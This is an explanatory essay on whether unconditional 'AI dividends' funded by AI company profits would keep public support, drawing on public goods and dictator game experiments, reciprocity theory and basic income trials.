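# Reciprocity and public support for unconditional AI dividends

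## AI dividends, reciprocity and what it means for a payment to last

An AI dividend is a regular payment to members of the public, funded by the profits, taxes or shares of artificial intelligence companies. The name comes from company finance, where a dividend is the part of its profit that a firm pays to shareholders. Politicians in the United States and Britain took up the phrase in 2026. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) quotes Talarico as saying that if AI companies use the public's collective intellectual property, "then we want our royalty checks". *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (Axios, 2026) describes the US senator's proposal for a public fund that would hold half the shares of large AI companies and pay Americans a yearly dividend. Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, argues for a "National AI Dividend Fund"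 in *A Piece of the Machine*.

The economic reasoning behind these plans starts from wages, the main income of most households. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which machines come to perform every essential task. In this model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, while the share going to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, rises towards one. Few people own much of that capital. The paper cites a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and one above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares, on a scale of inequality where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. A dividend would pass some of the owners' income to everyone else. Including people who do no paid work makes this politically difficult.

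The phrase "AI dividend" refers to two different designs. In the AI Pledge for Humanity, a public statement whose signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, it means a "permanent, unconditional income floor" for everyone. Alex Bores, who ran for the US House of Representatives in New York, uses it for a form of insurance. His policy memo, quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), describes payments that start "if and when" AI meaningfully displaces American workers. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three triggers for the payments: a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, a squeeze on wages in the affected sectors, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth.

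The difference affects how neighbours see recipients. A permanent payment continues in good times, when a person living on it could probably find a job. Insurance like Bores's pays only once work has become scarce or badly paid, when it is harder to accuse anyone of idleness. However, the justifications for the two designs overlap more than the designs do. Bores also argues that AI companies built their wealth on the public's data, ideas and work, which is a reason to pay people whether or not they have lost anything.

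### Universal and unconditional

A payment is universal if it goes to every member of the population, whatever their income or need. It is unconditional if it requires no work, job search, training or other activity. A basic income is a regular cash payment to individuals that is both universal and unconditional. Writers often conflate the two properties, and the standard definitions encourage this. The definition in *About basic income*, from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), lists "universal" and "unconditional" as separate characteristics but places the absence of a means test (a check on income or wealth) under "unconditional". It is clearer to count a means test as a limit on universality, because a programme can check people's incomes without asking them to do anything, and the resentment at issue is toward people who do nothing.

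Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018 was unconditional but not universal. According to De Wispelaere (2017) in *Basic Income*, the state paid €560 a month to 2,000 people who had all been receiving basic unemployment benefits. They had no duties in return, but nobody with a job could enter the trial. By contrast, the participation income that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1996 is open to everyone regardless of income or need, but it pays only those who do something socially useful, such as caring for a relative, studying or volunteering. Strictly, its payments are not universal, since a person who refuses every activity gets nothing.

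An AI dividend need not have either property. A government could tax AI companies and send the money only to displaced workers who enrol in retraining. Growiec and his co-authors observe that no country has yet permanently introduced a universal basic income. Evidence on whether an unconditional dividend would keep its support therefore has to come from experiments, surveys, and programmes that share some of its features.

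### The free-rider argument

A free rider takes a share of what others produce and contributes nothing, though able to. The classic cases involve a shared good, such as an irrigation ditch that every farmer uses and only some help to dig. A purely selfish person would free ride whenever it benefited him, and would object to others doing so only when it harmed him. Many people behave differently. *Strong Reciprocity and the Welfare State* (Fong, Bowles and Gintis, 2004) defines strong reciprocity as a disposition to cooperate and share with others who are disposed to do the same, even at a personal sacrifice, and to punish those who break the rules of cooperation, even when punishing them takes a large sacrifice and brings no later gain. The willingness to act without later gain separates it from tit-for-tat, where a person returns favours and injuries because doing so will benefit him in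 future dealings.

From here the worry about an unconditional dividend goes in four steps.

1. Many people cooperate only if others do, and some will pay to punish those who do not. This is an empirical claim about motives.
2. A person who takes the dividend and does not work looks like a free rider. How the person looks to others is an empirical matter; whether the person really is a free rider is partly a moral one.
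3. Voters who see free riding withdraw their support from the programme. This is empirical.
4. When support falls, the government cuts or ends the payment. This is empirical as well, and it concerns institutions more than psychology.

The claim about motives has the firmest support. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) conclude in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* that many people cooperate voluntarily if others treat them fairly, and punish those who do not cooperate. Fong and colleagues expect most groups of any size to also contain selfish people and pure altruists.

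These findings apply less directly to the dividend. In a typical experiment, everyone knows exactly what each player could have contributed, but voters don't know this about the recipients of a national programme and have to rely on impressions. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found only limited reductions in work, which should reassure voters who look at the data. But a few conspicuous free riders may shape opinion more than the average does, so a programme could lose support even if free riding is rare.

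Fong and colleagues draw their evidence on the withdrawal of support from research about aid to the poor. They interpret it as showing that people are willing to help, but stop when they think recipients are not trying hard enough to support themselves. In one experiment they report, subjects were randomly paired with real welfare recipients and gave significantly more to a recipient who said she would like to work than to one who said she would not. The random pairing rules out the explanation that stingy people simply call the poor lazy as an excuse. But these subjects were giving money to someone else, whereas a voter who wants to stop an idle neighbour's universal dividend has to give up his own. Strong reciprocity predicts that some voters would accept that loss, just as players in experiments pay to punish. Experiments on charity cannot establish how many would do so, or how large a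 cheque they would give up.

Psychologists have least to say about the last step in the argument. Unpopular programmes can survive for years where legislatures struggle to pass anything. Popular programmes can also shrink, and a government may cut a payment because its revenue has collapsed, whatever voters think of the recipients. A cut is therefore weak evidence for the argument unless there is evidence that resentment came first.

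Some scholars hold a stronger version. Bowles and Gintis also presented their theory in a Boston Review essay, where they denied that self-interest explains opposition to the welfare state. In reply, the political scientist Steven Teles thought the evolutionary part of their case unnecessary, because about a century of social policy already shows reciprocity to be "a necessary part of any durable system of social provision". His claim covers every lasting programme, so a single long-lived payment with no duty attached would refute it. He also generalises from a period when human labour produced most of the income that governments redistributed, and AI might change that.

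### Taking from nobody

Free riding requires someone else to do the work that supports the free rider. If machines produce the wealth, a person who lives on a dividend may be taking from nobody, since his staying at home doesn't make anyone else work longer hours. And if machines come to do every job better and more cheaply than he could, he may no longer be "able to" contribute in the sense used in the definition.

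Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and leading advocate of basic income, gave the general form of this reply in the same exchange with Bowles and Gintis, long before the current AI proposals. He distinguishes two things people might mean by a fair benefit. The first is solidarity, where I help you because I could have been in your place and trust that you would then have helped me. Solidarity gives people a reason to check whether the recipient would have helped, and a work test is a rough way of checking. The second is a fair share of a pool of resources to which everyone is equally entitled. A person who draws such a share has not received help, so they have nothing to repay.

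The common-inheritance argument holds that everyone is owed a share of wealth that rests on nature or on knowledge built up by past generations. Van Parijs starts with Thomas Paine, who argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1796) that every young adult should receive an unconditional grant because everyone owns the Earth equally. He then adds inherited technology, quoting the political economist Gar Alperovitz, who compared today's technical progress to a pebble on top of a mountain of earlier achievements, and Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, who attributed at least two-thirds of the average American's income to the luck of being born in the United States. The AI Pledge for Humanity applies the argument to AI, on the ground that the systems learned from what people in general had written, drawn and recorded, and rest on research that the public paid for.

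The reply is strongest when machines do nearly everything. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, if some essential tasks still need people, labour keeps a stable share of income even in the long run. While people are still needed, which could be for a long time, a dividend that relied on income tax would take from people who work, and the usual complaint would apply. A dividend funded by a tax on AI profits or by publicly held shares would take nothing directly from wages, though investors and engineers may object that it takes from them. Whether they are right depends on how much of the profit one thinks they were entitled to, which experiments can't settle.

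Even if Van Parijs's argument shows that a recipient who does not work need not be a free rider, voters may still see that person as one. He acknowledges this problem when he says that egalitarians must first "make people realize how much we are given".

### Three tests of durability

To ask whether a payment "lasts" is to ask three things, and a programme can do well on one and badly on another.

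The first test is adoption, which means a government enacts the payment as a standing programme. A pilot does not count. Finland's trial, for example, was due to end after two years however well it went.

The second test is survival in law. Later governments can repeal the payment, suspend it, or keep it but add a work requirement, which would make it conditional. In *The stability of basic income*, De Wispelaere and Morales (2015) treat this as a political problem separate from winning enactment, and argue that basic income is especially vulnerable to later changes of policy. They consider whether a bill of rights enforced by courts would protect it, and advise supporters not to rely on that alone. An insurance scheme such as Bores's would complicate this test, because the law could stay in force for decades without ever triggering a payment.

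The third test is real value, meaning what the payment will buy. If *D* is the payment in dollars and *P* is the price level, set at 1 in the starting year, the real value is *D*/*P*. After ten years of 3% annual inflation, a payment fixed at $1,000 buys about $744 worth of goods at the original prices, and nobody has to vote for that cut. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use the term drift for the change in a policy's effects when its rules stay the same and the world around it changes. They point out that opponents can achieve a lot by blocking an update, even to a policy with broad public support, and that blocking attracts less attention than repeal. For example, the US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2022 inflation had reduced its real value by 27.4%, according to *Litigating Policy Drift*.

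Raising the payment automatically with prices prevents this loss, but may not be enough in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a dividend starts at 10% of the average income and rises only with prices, while average real income grows by 10% a year. After ten years the dividend still buys as much as it did at the start, but equals less than 4% of the average income. Growiec and colleagues therefore discuss tying the payment to total output or to capital, and they expect the owners of capital to lobby against it. If the owners succeed, the dividend will shrink relative to the economy for reasons unrelated to resentment of the idle. If the dividend comes from a fund of shares, its value also rises and falls with the market, so checking whether politics has eroded it requires looking at the payout formula as well as the amount paid.

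Support in a poll measures none of these directly. A respondent who approves of an AI dividend has not had to find the money, give up another programme or vote against a party she otherwise likes. Politicians can also endorse basic income without committing time, money or political capital to it, which De Wispelaere calls "cheap support". Answers also depend heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 10% chose direct cash and 57% chose free public services. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people. The organisation suspects that respondents want services but do not trust governments to provide them, which would make the answers consistent. A campaigner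 could still quote either number. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and two-thirds of it was under 35, so neither figure describes the opinion of any country's voters.

Public opinion may well influence all three outcomes, and each kind of evidence captures a different part of that influence. Laboratory games can isolate a motive because the experimenter controls what each player earns and must pay to punish others, but the groups are small, the stakes are usually low and no legislature is involved. Survey experiments get closer to the policy by randomly changing one detail of a recipient or programme and comparing the answers, but those answers have no consequences for the respondents. Real programmes involve actual money, elections and budgets, which makes it hard to tell whether resentment, a recession or a change of government decided what happened to them.

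## Public goods games with and without punishment

Most of the laboratory evidence that people cooperate conditionally, and will pay to punish those who do not cooperate, comes from the public goods game. Each player receives tokens worth real money and chooses how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give each player's payoff as

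*y* − *g* + *a* × *G*

where *y* is the number of tokens the player starts with, *g* is the number he puts in, *G* is the total that the whole group puts in, and *a* is what every player gets back for each token in the pot. The experimenter sets *a* below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players. A token in the pot then returns less than a token to the person who gave it, and more than a token to the group.

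Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens, and paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token put in the pot. Several of the best-known later experiments kept those values. If all four players put in everything, each gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody puts in anything, each keeps 20. If three put in everything and the fourth keeps his tokens, he ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others with 24. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping his 20 tokens than by contributing them, because contributing costs him 20 and brings back only 8. Four players who care only about money will therefore finish with 20 each when they could have had 32.

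### Conditional cooperation

Real players start by contributing well above zero, then gradually give less. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment, in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the tokens. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing. Players may have gradually learned that they earn more by not giving, or many may have been willing to give all along, but only if others did.

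Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested the second reading directly. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. Each student also chose a single contribution without knowing the others' choices. A die roll then selected one student in each group whose contribution would be taken from the table, based on the average of the other three students' single contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

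Half of them, 22 students, were conditional cooperators, meaning they gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who wrote zero on every line. Six raised their contributions until the others reached about ten tokens and then lowered them, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, sorted new players by the same method and found fairly similar proportions, with 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free riders and 12% with the rise-and-fall pattern.

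Only four of the 22 "conditional cooperators" matched the others exactly, and most gave a bit less than the others did, so the label is somewhat generous. But contributions would fall even if three players in a group of four matched perfectly, each giving the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, as long as the fourth never gave. If the matchers start at 10 tokens, each sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0, and gives 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. Contributions fall by a third every round, although the matchers are as willing to cooperate as they ever were. Fischbacher and his co-authors explain the usual decline in essentially this way, with the self-serving bias speeding it up.

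This mechanism is more worrying for a public programme than plain selfishness would be, because a minority who never contribute can cause a willing majority to stop contributing. The matchers would also cut back if they wrongly believed that others had stopped giving.

### Paying to punish

Suppose the players, after seeing who gave what, can each pay one token to remove three from another player. The free rider gained 12 tokens by keeping his 20, so four tokens spent on punishing him cancel the gain, and a fifth leaves him worse off than if he had contributed. Each token he withholds earns him 0.6, so one token of punishment offsets the gain from withholding five.

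Four tokens is a small cost if the three contributors share it. If one of them pays all of it, he falls from 24 tokens to 20, which is what he would have had if nobody had cooperated. Each contributor does better by leaving the punishment to someone else, so punishment has its own free-rider problem. The free rider also stays ahead after being punished, with 32 tokens, while the contributors have fewer than 23 on average. In a group that will not meet again, a player who cares only about money never punishes, and if everyone knows this, the threat of punishment is not credible.

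Fehr and Gächter tested that prediction on 112 students in Zurich in 1996. Their punishment was priced differently from the one above. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher paid one token for a single point, rising to 30 tokens for ten. Every group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between groups. In some sessions the same four people stayed together throughout. In others the computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so a player who punished someone had almost no chance of profiting from that person's better behaviour later.

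| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The reshuffled groups matter most for the theory of strong reciprocity, because punishers there gained nothing later. Players punished anyway, and contributions tripled. The results did not differ significantly when Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which no two players could meet again. The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the rest of the group, the more punishment he received. In the fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than all their tokens gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

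The same two economists published a second experiment in 2002 that put more emphasis on the fact that punishers gained nothing. They called the behaviour altruistic punishment, since one person pays for it and others enjoy the improved cooperation. In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, Fehr and Henrich (2003) write that cooperation flourished when players could target defectors for punishment and typically broke down when they could not. Anger seems to drive the punishment. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the working paper behind the first experiment, had already reported that free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, and that these were stronger the further the free rider fell below the group's standard.

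*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes an experiment that tested whether players punish in order to frighten others into contributing. The experiment hid all punishment until the end of the session. It reports that players still paid to punish and cooperated as much as in the standard game. Punishing someone could not have made them contribute more during play, although players may still have contributed because they expected punishment.

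These results come mostly from students in a few rich countries. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Students played in fixed groups of four and, when punishment was allowed, could spend one token to remove three from another member. In Melbourne, average contributions rose from 4.9 tokens without punishment to 14.1 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions at least weakly in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

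The reason was that some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and his co-authors call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, where contributions under punishment averaged 18 tokens, and common in Muscat and Athens. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities.

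Students punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where the public was readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They punished free riders harder where the public condemned these things. Each city had only one group of students, so this is thin evidence about national character. But it does suggest that reactions to idle recipients of a dividend could differ a good deal between countries, and that they would be harshest where people already take a strict view of benefit fraud.

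### Do the players understand the game?

The most damaging objection is that many contributors may have misread the payoffs. In a 1995 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, an average of 75% of participants cooperated. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) reports that he attributed about half of this cooperation to kindness and half to confusion. The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West later had people play with computers, which gain nothing from contributions, and found the same mixture of apparent conditional cooperators and apparent free riders. Players who match a computer's contributions may wrongly believe that giving is more profitable when others give, since there is no one for them to be fair to.

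Defenders can point out that all 44 students in the Zurich table experiment answered ten control questions correctly before playing. Burton-Chellew and West reply that people can pass such questions and still misunderstand how to earn the most. Experiments that change the payoffs provide better evidence. When matching others one for one helps the group at some levels of contribution but not at others, most strong conditional cooperators match only where it helps, which confused players would be unlikely to do. Fehr and Henrich add that players contribute much more when they will meet the same people again, so they clearly understand at least that part of the situation.

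Both sides have more trouble explaining a large recent experiment. Natalie Struwe, Esther Blanco and James Walker collected more than 2,000 decisions in games played only once, and varied how much a contribution benefited the group. The University of Innsbruck's *One-time cooperation decisions unaffected by increased benefits* reports that cooperation stayed around 40% regardless of the benefit, among both students and the general public. If people were weighing the good they did against its cost, they should have given more when giving did more good. They may instead have been following a rough rule about what a decent person gives, or they may not have taken in the numbers.

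The contribution tables therefore probably overstate the number of true conditional cooperators. The objection is weaker against punishment. A player can easily believe that putting tokens in the pot will make him money, but it is much harder to believe this about paying to reduce a stranger's earnings, especially if they will probably not meet again. The punishment in Zurich also fell on low contributors too consistently to be random error. Small stakes don't explain it either. Fehr and Henrich describe a bargaining game in Indonesia in which the sum at stake was worth three months' income, and such high stakes had little or no effect on people's willingness to reject unfair offers.

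### Revenge and waste

Punishment destroys both the money the punisher pays and the money the target loses. In the example with one free rider, the four players earn 116 tokens in total. Spending four tokens on punishment takes another 12 from the free rider and reduces the group's total to 100. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns 128 in each later round instead of 116 and recovers the loss in the second of those rounds. If he doesn't, or if the group breaks up before then, the loss is permanent.

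Fehr and Gächter's own figures follow this pattern. The option to punish lowered earnings at first in both fixed and reshuffled groups. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, and roughly 20% more by the tenth. Reshuffled groups earned more only in the last two rounds, by about 10% at the end. Whether punishment raises earnings therefore depends on how long the game lasts, and ten rounds was barely enough for people who kept changing partners.

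Revenge lowers the net payoff from punishment. Players in the 16-city experiment did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. The more punishment players received in one round, the more they spent in the next on punishing people who had given at least as much as they had. This effect was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the rest, so revenge is probably not the only motive. Herrmann and his co-authors also mention dislike of do-gooders who show others up, and a desire to come out ahead of others, which a player can satisfy by spending one token to remove three from someone else.

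### Punishment outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, accepts that people punish in experiments but doubts that this explains cooperation outside them. He finds little sign that individuals in the small societies anthropologists have studied make real sacrifices to punish free riders. People gossip about, mock and avoid the offender, which requires very little of each person, or they act together.

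Fehr and Gächter's working paper opens with a case that counts against Guala's view. During the American petrol shortage of 1979, drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed into the queue, and one motorist was shot dead for pushing in. A driver who starts a fight with a stranger can't expect much in return. The paper's other main example fits Guala's view at least as well as Fehr and Gächter's. In the British miners' strike of 1984, villages boycotted the shops and cinemas used by strike-breakers and their supporters, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. This punishment was severe, but an entire community carried it out together, and each person's share of the burden was small.

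Guala's objection gives supporters of a dividend little reassurance, because voting is also collective and costs each voter little. A voter who gives up his own dividend to stop his neighbour's loses one dollar for each dollar he removes, whereas one dollar spent on punishment in the laboratory removes three. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so he can express his disapproval with almost no risk to his own dividend. People might vote against a payment out of disapproval that they would never act on if they had to hand back their own cheque.

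Another difference is that a player can punish just the person who gave nothing, whereas abolishing a universal payment hurts everyone who receives it. Abolition is closer to what happens in games without punishment, where players can get back at a free rider only by no longer contributing, which hurts the other contributors too. A work requirement would let voters target the people they resent, which is one reason to expect the pressure on a dividend to take that form.

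### Money from outside and money from the pot

Now suppose every player in the basic game also receives *D* tokens from outside, whatever he does. His payoff becomes *D* + *y* − *g* + *a* × *G*. If *D* is 10, each player gets 42 under full cooperation and 30 under no cooperation, while a lone free rider gets 54 and the others get 34. The free rider still gains 12 by keeping his tokens. However large *D* is, it adds the same amount to a player's payoff in every outcome, so the differences between outcomes don't change.

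A payment out of the pot works differently. In a game that rewards contribution, the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, as before, but returns it to the players in proportion to what each put in. A player then gets back 1.6 tokens for each one he gives, so he gains by giving. The experimenter can also set aside a share *s* of the pot for an equal, unconditional payment to all four players, and divide only the rest by contribution. Each token a player gives then returns 1.6 × (1 − *s*) through his own contribution and 0.4 × *s* through the payment, for a total of 1.6 − 1.2 × *s*. The last two columns below show the results when three players put in everything and one puts in nothing.

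| Share of the pot paid equally to all | Return on each token given | Earnings of the free rider | Earnings of each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 20 | 32 |
| A quarter | 1.3 | 26 | 30 |
| Half | 1.0 | 32 | 28 |
| All | 0.4 | 44 | 24 |

The bottom row is the ordinary public goods game, an extreme case in which everything people produce together goes out as an unconditional payment. When only a quarter of the pot goes out this way, a player still earns more by contributing, though a free rider now costs each of the others two tokens. At one half, the incentive to contribute disappears. So a modest unconditional payment from the pot need not stop selfish people from contributing, but even a small one gives contributors a grievance.

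Dalarna University, in Sweden, compared the equal payments that the United States proposed during the pandemic, of $600 or $2,000 a person, to the public goods game, where people who contribute little or nothing still share in what others put in. Elon Musk expects robots to produce an immense surplus that could fund a "universal high income". That money would come from outside the game, since no person's work would produce it. ECAEF, a think tank critical of basic income, reports Musk's view but doubts that things will go so smoothly.

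An AI dividend paid from publicly held shares or a tax on AI profits looks to most wage earners like money from outside the group, since a nurse who works fewer hours does not shrink her neighbour's dividend. To the investors and engineers, it comes out of a pot they helped to fill. People are partly arguing about who counts as a player. On the common-inheritance argument, everyone has already contributed to the pot, so nobody is free riding.

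One could also dispute the classification because the government could use the money in other ways, such as cutting income tax or hiring teachers. On this view, a dividend takes from a common pot even if robots produced the money in it. The argument is arguably too broad, since it applies to any public revenue, but voters may find it natural when schools are short of staff.

The rule for setting the payment can also determine whether a dividend comes partly out of wages. If the government pays out whatever the fund earns, the payment shrinks when AI companies have a bad year. If it has promised a fixed sum, taxpayers must make up the shortfall, partly from their wages. Supporters may therefore have to choose between a dependable income floor and being able to say that nobody's work pays for the dividend.

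Even if the dividend were funded entirely by outside money, the original gap of 12 tokens would remain. People would still need to support roads, courts and hospitals, and someone who lived on his dividend would pay little income tax towards them. Others would no longer have grounds to complain that he was living off them, but they could still complain that he had stopped doing his share of everything else. The arithmetic also treats the tokens as plain money. Work takes up time, and someone with a secure income may decide that he values free time more. People also may not treat a windfall like money they have earned. In an experiment on climate change by Mokos (2024), participants cooperated more when they had to earn their starting tokens.

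### Basic income in the laboratory

A handful of experiments have added a basic income to a task that people do for pay. *Unconditional Endowment and Acceptance of Taxes* (Tena Estrada and Luong, 2024) reviews them and adds another. In the first of two studies by Toshiji Kawagoe, 60 students solved multiplication problems, and those who moved to a basic income financed by tax solved more. In his second study, which used sudokus, the basic income made no difference. Cabrales and colleagues gave some participants a basic income while threatening them with replacement by a robot. Neither the threat nor the payment reduced their effort. In an experiment by Jokipalo, in which participants played employers and employees, a basic income was associated with greater effort by the employees.

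Haigner and colleagues' 2012 experiment comes closest to a payment from the pot. Groups of three played eight five-minute periods. In each period, players could add up numbers for themselves at €0.30 per correct answer, do the same and share the proceeds with the group, or surf the internet. One version had no tax. Another taxed all earnings at 50% and divided the money among the group. The basic income version also had the 50% tax, but gave everyone €15 at the start.

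Participants chose the internet 4% of the time in the two versions with a tax, and never in the version without one. Taxes raised an average of €14.43 per person, almost enough to cover the €15. Output was about 12% lower with the basic income than without any tax, but the difference was not statistically significant. Incomes were more equal with the basic income. These results are mildly encouraging about work but less informative about leisure, because the participants had come to a laboratory to earn money and had nothing else to do there for 40 minutes, unlike someone with a child or a garden at home.

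Tena Estrada and Luong came closest to comparing the two sources of money. They set up a computer in a public employment office in Vigo, Spain, in early 2021 and analysed results from 214 visitors with an average age of 43. Each visitor had eight minutes for small paid tasks, such as counting the zeros in a grid, and could stop at any time. One group received nothing in advance, and a second received €3 as a plain fee. The third group also received €3, but learned that it came partly from other participants' earnings and had to say whether they would give half of their own earnings to future participants.

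Visitors who got the plain €3 earned an average of €2.08 from the tasks, about the same as the €2.04 earned by those who got no advance payment. Those whose €3 came partly from other participants earned only €1.69, and at least a quarter of them earned nothing. The difference between this group and the group with no advance payment was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), while the difference between the two groups that received €3 fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

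This appears to fit the distinction between outside money and money from the pot. Tena Estrada and Luong suggest that the third group felt pressed to give something back but doubted that the other recipients deserved it. Their design can't confirm this, because the third group differed from the second in two ways. Its members knew where the money came from, and they were asked to give away half of what they earned. Anyone who agreed halved their own pay, which is reason enough to work less. Yet the 52 people who agreed earned more than the 18 who refused (€1.85 against €1.21), although with so few refusals the difference could be due to chance. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to tell people where the money came from without asking them for anything.

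All these experiments measure how hard people work, not whether those who work would vote to end the payment. Researchers have only begun to study support for a basic income in the laboratory. Jacob, Igersheim and Jaoul-Grammare (2025), in *Unconditional basic income and social preferences*, sort participants by whether they care most about the total, equality or the position of the worst off, and relate this to their support for a basic income. This tests people's ideas about fair shares, and reciprocity may affect support differently.

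Support may also depend on mistaken beliefs about other people, as the behavior of matching players in the public goods game suggests. A German field trial gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* reports that recipients were likely to go on working full-time. According to WU Vienna, the Austrian university where Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, discussed the findings, both the public and academic experts had substantially overestimated how much people would cut back their work. A conditional cooperator who expected the same cutback would have had a reason to withdraw support before any recipient left a job.

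## Experiments on sharing earned and unearned money

People may judge a free rider less harshly when nobody else worked for the money he shares in. Economists have tested a simple version of this idea with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In most experiments, people give something, although a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. *Do haves count have-nots' work?* (Ogawa, Takemoto and colleagues, 2009) cites a survey of such experiments in which average gifts ranged from 13% to 50% of the sum.

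### Who worked for the money

In most of these experiments, the experimenter provides the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn it by answering 17 questions from the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. High scorers got $40 to divide, and low scorers got $10. When nobody, including the experimenter, could trace a decision to the person who made it, 95% of dictators gave nothing. In an earlier experiment with the same anonymity but unearned money, about 60% gave nothing.

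People evidently keep more of the money they have worked for. How they view a stranger who has not worked is less clear, because recipients in such experiments usually have nothing to do. Ogawa and colleagues varied the work done by both dictators and recipients, with 108 students at a university in Kyoto as dictators. The work was a 15-minute test of addition and subtraction. Dictators who did no work received 1,200 yen, about $11, and those who worked received up to that amount, depending on their score. The recipients' work produced no money for anyone, but the dictators learned roughly how well the recipients had done.

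| Average share given away | Recipient did not work | Recipient worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator did not work | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Dictator worked | 11.1% | 10.1% |

Dictators who had earned their money gave away about a tenth of it, whether or not the recipient had worked. Dictators with unearned money gave more, and gave the most, 27.5%, to recipients who had worked. The recipient's work had a statistically significant effect on how much dictators gave, but its effect on whether they gave anything fell just short of significance. The 27.5% figure comes from only 18 dictators. They had also sat idle while the recipients did sums for no pay, so they may have wanted to compensate the recipients more than to reward effort.

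Even so, the result casts some doubt on the argument that nobody will mind idleness when the money is unearned. These students were more generous with money they had not worked for, but they still seemed to prefer giving it to someone who had made an effort. The public could likewise be more generous with an AI dividend and still demand a work requirement.

### Windfalls and shared risk

One explanation for why people share money more freely when it comes by luck is from anthropology. A hunter who catches a large animal has more than his family can eat, but on other days he catches nothing. If hunters share, everyone eats more regularly. In *Social sharing and risk reduction* (2002), Tatsuya Kameda and his co-authors proposed that this problem shaped how people think about windfalls today, making them more willing to share a resource when getting it is uncertain. They found this pattern among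 students in Japan and the United States, two countries with different ideas about fair distribution.

In *The logic of social sharing*, Kameda, Takezawa and Hastie extend this idea with computer simulations of how a norm of treating uncertain resources as common property could evolve. Under this norm, the finder of a windfall never had an exclusive claim to it, so sharing it is not charity. Supporters of an AI dividend want voters to believe something similar about AI profits.

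However, sharing of this kind works as insurance only if different people are lucky at different times. A successful hunter gives meat away today because he may need his neighbour's meat next week. A company that owns the best AI models may stay ahead for years, and its shareholders have little reason to expect they will ever need help from people who own no shares. If the instinct to share windfalls depends on people taking turns at being lucky, it may be weak in this case.

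Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, in *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, found evidence of such turn-taking in a laboratory foraging game. Participants could forage in a patch with high but erratic returns or one with low, steady returns, and could give what they found to others. Those with steady returns hardly shared. Among those with erratic returns, sharing rose dramatically over time through reciprocal relationships they formed themselves. A person who never had anything to give back would have been a poor partner in these relationships.

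By contrast, the field study *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (2002) finds that in a community of Torres Strait islanders, north of Australia, people who took shares without reciprocating did not lose out. More than 80% of sharing relationships between households went one way, and those who gave more did not predictably receive more. *Hadza meat sharing* likewise finds that sharing among the Hadza of Tanzania does not fit the insurance theory. A successful hunter does not control who gets the meat, and may hunt partly to become a more desirable neighbour.

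These communities show that people can tolerate free riders when sharing a valued resource. But the communities are small, and a generous hunter can gain status among people who know him, which a taxpayer or shareholder cannot do through an anonymous national payment.

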